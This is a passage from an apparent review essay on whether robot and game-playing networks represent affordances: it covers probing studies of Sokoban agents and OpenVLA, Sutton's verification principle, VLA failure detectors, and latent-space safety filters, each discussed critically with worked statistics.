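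The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from these 32 numbers, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The possible answers to each were up, down, left, right and never. "Never" was the right answer for most squares, so they scored the probes with a measure that gives all five answers equal weight. The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the contents of the square. Giving the latent-state probes the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved their results, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at that square.

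The probes also showed the plan developing as routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes dropped a blocked route and formed another. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes became better at predicting its later actions, which suggests that the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

To test whether the plan affected behaviour, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

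| Layer changed | Agent's own path: probe vectors | Agent's own path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely between random vectors, so those averages are rough. This is still strong evidence that the agent uses what the probes found. The effect was weaker for boxes, especially in the first layer.

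In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how a similar Sokoban network constructs its plans. The network stores future moves in parts of its latent state that they call path channels. The weights connecting these channels encode how each possible action changes position. For example, if a channel contains a planned move to the right from one square, the weights can extend the plan to the next square on the right. At obstacles, the network places negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can emerge.

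### What a plan leaves out

Bush and colleagues defined their labels by what the agent later did, so their probes predict what it will do. The label "never" covers both a wall, which the agent cannot enter, and an empty square that it has no reason to visit. In the levels with two routes, a square used only by the long route was correctly labelled "never" until the researchers intervened, although the agent could have walked there all along. A perfect probe for these labels would therefore not show which alternatives were open to the agent.

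The network could still follow the long route when the intervention altered its plan. The findings of Taufeeque and colleagues suggest how this is possible. The weights contain general information about what each move does, which the network can combine with the positions of the walls to work out a route when it needs one, just as someone who can multiply does not have to keep every product in mind. The latent state would contain the plan and perhaps a few routes under consideration, while most of the information about alternatives would stay in the weights.

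This is compatible with Bickhard's account, which allows many indications to stay dormant until the situation requires them. But probing an agent's latent state could miss most of its action possibilities, because the network may not have calculated them yet.

### Probing OpenVLA

Two studies from 2025 probed OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters trained on nearly a million robot demonstrations. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version trained further on ten simulated tasks that each involved putting a black bowl on a plate. They trained linear probes at all 33 levels of the network to predict relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate. They trained other probes to predict whether the gripper had grasped an object and which object it should move towards next.

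Most probes were more than 90% accurate, but Lu and colleagues give no baseline, and high accuracy can be easy to reach. They removed labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but if a remaining label was true in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicted "false" would still be 95% accurate. They acknowledge that the tasks varied too little. The robot always moved towards a bowl and then towards the same plate, so a probe could often identify the next target by detecting whether the gripper was holding something.

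The label "should move towards" also describes the next step in the task rather than all the steps available. All the recordings came from successful attempts, so the probes had no failed grasps to help them learn to distinguish a bowl the robot could pick up from one it could not.

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for something closer to a transition model. They began with the network's initial description of the camera image, e, averaged over the whole picture. They then trained probes to predict how this description would change over the next K steps:

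Δ = e_{t+K} − e_t

The probes received the network's activations at step t. The researchers measured success with R², the share of the variation in Δ that a probe predicts, on four sets of simulated tasks. The best probes reached between 0.09 and 0.18 when predicting one step ahead, and between 0.52 and 0.67 when predicting thirty steps ahead. The scores were probably higher at thirty steps because small random changes matter less over longer periods.

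Probes that received only the initial description e did worse in every comparison, and in twelve of the sixteen the best probe used both e and the later activations. The results therefore mainly show that the later activations add information to e. For an early version of OpenVLA, probes that used the activations did not consistently outperform those that received only e, which suggests the network acquired this information through training.

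Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but their recordings contain only the actions the robot chose. The probes therefore learned what follows from the usual actions, as a next-frame model trained on household videos would. The results do not test whether the network has information about what would happen if the robot did something else. The probes might not even need information about the objects in the scene, because much of the change in the picture could come from the arm's own movement, which the probes could predict from the robot's next few actions.

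Neither study changed OpenVLA's activations to test whether the robot's behavior would change. Molinari and colleagues say that averaging over the whole picture prevented them from doing so. Both groups nevertheless propose using probes to supervise robots. Lu and colleagues connected their probes to a symbolic reasoning system that could detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on a plate and inside a drawer. Molinari and colleagues suggest turning the predicted changes into readable features so that a person could veto an action. But an R² of 0.67 leaves a third of the variation unexplained, and averaging over the whole picture could easily hide a small change, such as a cup tipping over.

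A third study, *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026), examined the codes that robot policies use for their own movements. It used 27,271 recordings of a robot arm to test how well a classifier could recover verbs such as "push" and "fold" from these codes. Codes designed only to reproduce the movements lost some of the information about verbs. The researchers then trained a new code from which a language model also had to reconstruct the robot's instruction. A policy using the new code completed 71.9% of simulated trials, compared with 42.7% for one using the ordinary code.

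The classifier identified the verbs only slightly better from the new code, scoring 39.1 out of 100 compared with 37.3 for the ordinary version. The difference was larger in the policy's learned descriptions of the codes (43.7 and 38.3). Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that readable verbs caused the improvement. The verbs describe movements the robot made, so these results do not show whether the policy represents other movements the robot could have made.

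### Affordances in vision networks

Vision networks have no plans, so a probe that finds affordances in them cannot be detecting a plan instead. In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on six networks to mark the parts of objects that afford different actions, using a dataset with seven kinds of affordance. Networks that an earlier test had ranked higher for information about three-dimensional shape did better. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction helped most with CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures to text. It hardly helped DINOv2, which learned from images alone and already ranked highest for shape. Six networks are a small sample for a correlation, but the effect of adding depth supports the view that information about shape matters for identifying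 affordances.

They then looked at DINOv3, a later network of the same family, whose features separate objects into parts such as handles and blades. They used its description of a mug's handle to search for similar parts in other pictures. In pictures that showed little except ring shapes, every ring matched, whatever its colour or material, but in pictures of whole objects, rings that did not belong to a cup matched much less well. The network's description of a part therefore depends on both the part's shape and the kind of object it belongs to. This could be a disadvantage for a robot with a hook, which could lift many objects by a ring.

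Zhang and colleagues obtained information about actions from Flux, a network that generates images from text. Flux gives each word in a prompt attention weights, which determine how strongly the word influences each region of the picture. The researchers used a version of Flux to edit pictures with prompts such as "add a hand to hold the knife" and recorded the weights for the verb. The weights were concentrated where a hand would touch the object, even in some cases where the network did not draw the hand. Without further training, combining these weights with DINOv3's object parts located affordances about as well as methods trained on pictures of people using objects.

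Unlike the Sokoban and OpenVLA probes, these results cover many possible actions, but the actions are not specific to a particular agent. The labels and the generated hands reflect what people do with objects, so they would be the same for a gripper and a suction cup, as would the affordance masks that some VLAs learn. A robot would still have to relate this information to its own body.

### Prediction without a readable state

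Probes can also fail to find information that a network would seem to need. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) built a small network that receives four fluctuating signals and predicts their next values. The network's action a changes one signal by 2a. In one version, two predictors read the same latent state, but only one also receives the current action. That predictor had about 81% less error, so it was accounting for the network's own effect on the signal.

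In another version, the network alternated between bursts of action and quiet periods. Ye trained it to distinguish the bursts, the 50 steps after each burst, and the rest of the quiet periods. A linear probe still detected only 12.3% of the post-burst steps. A probe for whether the network was currently acting was right 70% of the time, which Ye attributes mainly to the action's effect on the current input.

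Ye then gave the network an extra input, a running record of its recent actions:

τ_t = 0.95 τ_{t−1} + 0.05 |a_t|

Adding the record as an input raised the share of moments detected from 12.3% to 56.5%. This is not surprising, because the record contains much of the answer. Fifty steps after a burst, it still has about 8% of its value at the end of the burst (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). But it hardly changed the predictor's advantage from receiving the current action, which was 80.7% with the record and 81.1% without it. Ye concludes that a system can allow for its own actions without representing them in a readable form.

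The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports only a narrower claim. In these versions of the experiment, an action affects the signal immediately, so storing it after its effect has passed would do little to improve prediction. The better predictor also receives the current action directly, so the latent state does not need to contain it. The network may therefore have discarded information it did not need. Most of the results also come from a single training run on simple artificial signals.

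Ye also tested whether a readable state would last. One network's actions came from its own state, while another's were replaced with random noise that had similar statistics. Both were trained to report whether an action was under way, and they reached 95.3% and 91.9% accuracy. When this training stopped, the first network's accuracy was 94.9%, but the second's fell to 53.9%. Ye argues that a network maintains such a state only if the state helps with prediction. However, the weights stayed fixed during this test, so the second network could not have unlearned anything. Its earlier score may instead have depended on the constant weight adjustments during training.

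### Looking for actions not taken

If a probe fails to find an action possibility, a researcher cannot conclude that the agent lacks the information. The information may be in the weights, as in Sokoban, or available from the input, as in Ye's network. It may also show only in the agent's choices across many goals, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A successful probe can also be misread, since it may have found the agent's plan rather than an action possibility, or information that the agent never uses.

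A more direct search would need labels for actions that the agent did not take. In a simulator, a researcher could save a situation, try several actions from it and record which ones succeed. A probe could then learn to predict all these results from the agent's latent state before it acts. For comparison, the researcher could train the same probe on the raw camera image and on the latent state of an untrained network.

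Two experimental changes would help separate possible actions from planned ones. Suppose a robot has a mug and a sponge within reach. Changing the instruction from "pick up the mug" to "pick up the sponge" should alter a reading of the robot's plan, but not a reading of whether it could pick up the mug. Fixing the mug to the table while the robot is reaching for the sponge should alter the reading for the mug but leave the plan the same. The robot would have to see that the mug was fixed, because its latent state cannot reflect a change that does not affect its inputs.

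An intervention could then test whether the robot uses the second reading to select actions. If lowering the reading for "could pick up the mug" made the robot choose a different cup when asked for something to drink from, that would be evidence that it does. The researcher would also have to check that the change had not altered the plan directly, as the Sokoban interventions did.

The distinction matters for safety inspections. A probe for a robot's plan could detect that the robot's arm is about to cross a space where someone is standing. It would be much less useful for predicting what the robot could do under a different instruction, because that plan might not exist until someone gave the instruction.

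## Checking whether a representation is right

A robot can check a representation by comparing what it anticipated with what happened, without any description of its own latent state. A safety inspector, however, must first establish what the robot anticipates and then find out whether that anticipation is correct. Long before he helped develop Horde, Richard Sutton argued that AI systems most need the robot's kind of check.

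### Sutton's verification principle

Sutton (2001) argues in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only if it can check that knowledge itself. He reasons that if the system cannot detect its own mistakes, people have to find and fix them, so its knowledge can never grow beyond what people can monitor.

A system may be able to verify only some of its knowledge. The chess computer Deep Blue checked a move by searching through the positions that could follow. But people had tuned the function that scored those positions, and Deep Blue never assessed it. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own scoring function. Board games also have fixed rules, so programmers can enter the result of every move by hand. They cannot do this for most everyday actions. Sutton's example is taking a bagel to a colleague who may not be in her office.

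In a companion essay, Sutton (2001) points out that a robot may be unable to verify its knowledge even when that knowledge is connected to its sensors. A robot might recognise doorways and steer towards them, but if it does not register when it fails to get through one, it cannot correct its idea of a doorway. Similarly, a robot with a chair detector relies on people to tell it which things are chairs. If it also has a routine for sitting down and can measure whether it succeeded, it can correct a detector for "sittable things" by itself. The robot can then verify whether an object affords sitting for its own body, which is not quite the same as whether the object is a chair, because a sturdy crate would pass and a doll's chair would fail.

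The principle seems too strong as a claim about acquiring knowledge. Sutton gives "Birds have wings" as an example of a statement that a database cannot verify, but language models get it right without having examined a bird. Their training tested their predictions only against what people had written. The principle is more convincing as a claim about keeping knowledge correct. If builders move a wall, a robot that cannot check its floor plan will keep using the old plan until someone corrects it.

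A robot's check on its representation is only as reliable as its measure of success. For example, Pinto and Gupta's force sensors could not detect a cup spilling.

### How many failures are too many

To test a predicted probability, the robot has to count failures. Suppose it predicts that each of 100 grasps will succeed with probability 0.8. If the predictions are right and the grasps are independent, the expected number of failures is 20, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4.

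| Failures in 100 grasps | Chance of at least this many if 0.8 is right |
|---|---|
| 25 | 13% |
| 28 | 3.4% |
| 30 | 1.1% |
| 35 | 0.03% |

Thirty failures are therefore cause for concern, but 25 are not. Setting the alarm at 28 would be reasonable for a single check, but a robot that checked every batch of 100 would raise a false alarm about once in 29 batches. It would also miss some real changes. For example, it would fail to detect a drop in the success rate to 0.7 in about 30% of batches. Twelve or fewer failures would also be suspicious, because they would suggest that the robot underestimates its success rate.

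Predictions are calibrated if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. But calibrated predictions can still be wrong about every object. Suppose a robot gives every grasp a 0.8 probability of success. Half its grasps are of mugs, which never slip, and half are of boxes, which slip 40% of the time. In 100 grasps, the robot will see about 20 failures, as predicted, even though 0.8 is wrong for both mugs and boxes. To discover this, it has to count the failures for each separately.

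### Actions the robot never tries

Counting outcomes provides no evidence about actions that the robot avoids. If the robot overestimates its chance of lifting a mug by the rim, it will try this and discover the error. If it underestimates the chance, it will keep using the handle, and the error may last indefinitely. There are also actions the robot should not try, such as pushing a glass off a table.

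Off-policy estimation can partly replace new attempts by using records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. The simplest method multiplies each recorded result by

π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where b is the probability with which the robot originally chose the action and π is the probability under the new policy. Suppose a robot made 1,000 grasps and chose the rim at random one time in ten. It gripped the rim 100 times and succeeded 60 times. For a policy that always grips the rim, each rim grasp has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each handle grasp has a weight of 0. The estimated success rate is 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.6.

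If the robot had never gripped the rim, b would be 0 and the calculation would be impossible. A world model could supply a prediction instead, but that prediction is what the robot needed to check. Long sequences are difficult to check even when the robot has tried every action. If it chose each of ten actions with probability ½, only about one recording in 1,024 would match a particular sequence. The robot's choice of action must also not depend on anything missing from the records. If operators had told the robot to grip the rim only on light mugs, and the records omitted weight, 0.6 would probably be too high for mugs in general.

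### Detecting failure from a VLA's features

An outsider can instead look for signs of failure inside the network. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that takes features from a VLA's last layer, before the network converts them into actions. The detector is a small second network that turns these features into a failure score at each step. It learns from recordings that are each labelled only as a success or a failure, so training raises the score throughout a failed attempt, including the part before anything went wrong.

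The researchers set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from earlier successful attempts. This method limits the share of new successes that trigger an alarm, as long as they resemble the earlier ones.

Accuracy here is the chance that a detector scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one, so guessing would get 50%. On simulated tasks outside the training data, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, it reached 87% for familiar tasks but only 64% for new ones. On three of the five benchmarks, successful attempts at new tasks also triggered more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed.

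Such tests can be misleading. One simulator stopped each attempt when the robot succeeded but let failures run to the time limit, so elapsed time alone would have perfectly separated failures from successes. The researchers therefore compared scores at the same moment in every attempt at a task. On the same simulator, SAFE could predict 40% of one VLA's failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to difficult starting scenes rather than to mistakes.

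In one recording, OpenVLA missed an object but still moved to the place where it was supposed to put the object down. SAFE raised an alarm, so the network's features contained evidence of a problem that its policy did not use. Connecting the alarm to the robot's controls would make the miss a system-detectable error, although the standard of success would still come from the people who labelled the recordings.

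Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that SAFE's training labels mix signs that a failure is coming with signs that it has already happened, such as features recorded after a robot has dropped a bowl. Their detector, VLA-TuG, therefore learns only from the part of each failed attempt before the failure, using failure times that another AI model estimated from video. They measured how many failures each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20.

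| Tasks not in the training data | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of familiar elements | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 25.1 | 25.8 |

The SAFE column shows results for SAFE's recurrent version, and π0.5 and GR00T are the VLAs that controlled the robot. Within LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's advantage was largest for new skills, but on a real robot neither detector did much better than chance at catching failures early.

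Podolinsky and colleagues set their threshold to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. On familiar tasks, both limits held whenever the method gave a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs where the method gave one, depending on the chosen target. The method gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, so engineers at least learn that the detector cannot meet their requirements.

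What an alarm means depends on how often the robot fails. If f is the failure rate, t the share of failures detected and u the share of successes that trigger an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = ft / (ft + (1 − f)u)

Suppose t is 0.8 and u is 0.2. An alarm then means an 80% chance of failure for a robot that fails half the time, but a 31% chance for one that fails one time in ten.

Another approach raises an alarm whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, which can cause false alarms because robots often cope with unfamiliar scenes. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the lighting, camera position, instructions and other conditions in 1,400 simulated attempts by OpenVLA, and 751 still succeeded. After 60 actions, their failure detector ranked a failure above a success 85% of the time. Without OpenVLA's internal features, it did so 79% of the time, so most of its accuracy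 came from the robot's commands and the type of change.

Other detectors from 2026 differ mainly in the data they need. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds attempts with altered images or instructions to the training and calibration data, partly to represent conditions the robot may meet later. In one calibration set, 8 of 50 ordinary attempts failed, compared with 94 of 117 altered ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no recorded failures, because it looks for unusual internal features and inconsistent plans. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to the VLA's weights and measures how much the resulting actions differ.

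### Safety filters in a learned latent space

A failure detector estimates whether the robot's present policy will fail. Reachability analysis asks whether any available action could still prevent a failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, apply it to the latent state z of a world model. Leaving out some details of training, they calculate

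V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a, and ℓ(z) is negative if z shows a failure. V is therefore negative if a failure has already happened or if every action leads to one.

Suppose a robot is lifting an open bag of sweets. Let ℓ be −1 if sweets have spilled and 1 if they have not. If the robot has jerked the bag so hard that a spill is inevitable, V is −1 even though every sweet is still inside. If slowing down would prevent the spill, V is 1. The filter checks each proposed action one step ahead. If the predicted V is too low, the filter substitutes the action it has learned is safest.

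The system takes camera images and readings of the robot's position as input. For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, and the other 300 were demonstrations, half of which ended in a spill. People labelled the images that showed spills, and a classifier learned ℓ from these labels. The system then learned V from imagined sequences of actions, without spilling more sweets.

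The researchers could measure V's accuracy in a simulated driving task, where they could calculate the right answer. The filter classified 97.6% of states correctly from images, compared with 98.0% for a version that received the car's true position. On the real arm, a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet.

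A wrong world model can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the driving model only on recordings of going straight and turning left, the filter treated states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. The filter for the arm, trained on red bags of Skittles, still worked with green and purple ones but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer M&M bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the bags as similar, while the world model could not predict how differently they would move.

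*When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a check that the robot can make while it works. The robot compares the latent state its world model predicted with the one inferred from the next image, and uses the size of recent errors to set a range of plausible states. The filter then uses the lowest value of V in that range, so larger errors make it more cautious. With the M&M bags, the filter might become more cautious after a bag moved unexpectedly, though perhaps too late to prevent the first spill.

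This check cannot detect anything that the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, in which case the filter must treat them alike. For instance, if a full mug and an empty one have the same latent state, the filter must either let the robot tip both or stop it from tipping either.

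### The same scene with a different body

V depends on which actions the robot can take, so two robots facing the same scene can have different values of V. A test like the one with the two-cell body in the corridor could help distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a robot faces a cup 4 centimetres wide and a mug 8 centimetres wide, and an engineer reduces its gripper's maximum opening from 10 centimetres to 6. A state that copies the scene should stay the same, whereas one that tracks possible actions should now indicate that the robot can still grasp the cup but no longer the mug.

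The camera should not show the gripper, or the image would change too. The network would need other evidence of the new limit, such as a reading from the gripper's motor or a memory of failed grasps. As a control, the engineer could reduce the opening only to 9 centimetres, which would alter the motor reading but leave both objects graspable.

Researchers could also test the representation by disabling a joint, which could put the mug out of reach, or by giving the robot a stick, which could bring a distant object within reach. The stick is a less controlled test because it may appear in the image.

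A network that stored only the widths of the objects and the gripper's opening could also seem to pass, because a linear probe could compute whether the mug was graspable by subtracting one width from the other. The retraining test that Vafa and colleagues used on Othello might help. A researcher could teach the network new labels for a few combinations of object and gripper, then see whether it extended them to combinations with similar widths or to combinations that allowed the same grasps.

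Some studies come near this test. Franchak and Adolph's data on pregnant women and doorways show affordances changing with the body, but they measure the women's abilities, not an internal state. The driving model trained without right turns is closer, because the smaller set of actions changed the filter's output for the same scenes. However, Nakamura and colleagues trained a new world model on different data rather than changing the body of a robot with a trained model and examining its latent state. The work on *SAFE* used two kinds of simulated robot, but it trained a separate detector for each and left open whether one detector could work across bodies.

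We can therefore only infer how a VLA's latent state would behave in the gripper test. If every robot in the training data had the same gripper, training would not have favored storing the gripper's opening, and the state would probably not change as required. The state would be more likely to change correctly if the network had been trained with many grippers and with information about each.

### What an inspector can compare

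Encodings are easier to inspect than interactive predictions. If a probe reads a mug's position from a latent state, an engineer can measure where the mug is and compare the two. The same measurement works for any robot in the room. A prediction that a grasp will succeed with probability 0.8 applies only to one gripper, with its present wear and control software. To check it, the engineer has to have that robot attempt the grasp many times or trust a simulator. Certifying single transitions, as Lu and colleagues propose, also requires repeated trials or a trusted simulator.

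Once a robot is at work, its anticipations are easier to check than its position codes. A household robot's sensors can register each failed grasp, but no one measures where the objects in the house are to check the robot's position codes. An accurate position code can also omit what matters, such as whether a mug is full. The robot's own checks have limits too, since it may discover that a glass is fragile only by breaking it.

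Comparing two representations does not show whether either is right. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) analyses two agents preparing for an object to reach a hand-off point. One estimates the object's distance and speed, and the other estimates the time remaining. Suppose the object will arrive in 4 seconds. If the first agent estimates 2.5 metres at 0.5 metres per second and the second estimates 5 seconds, they agree and both act a second late. The shared error would not matter if they only had to act at the same time, but to meet the object they need evidence from the object itself, such as a signal when it passes a landmark.

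Mastrogiovanni works this out mathematically and reports no experiment, but an inspector could make the same mistake by checking the robot's world model against a simulator built from the same recordings of Skittles bags. The two might give the same answer about an M&M bag, and both could be wrong.
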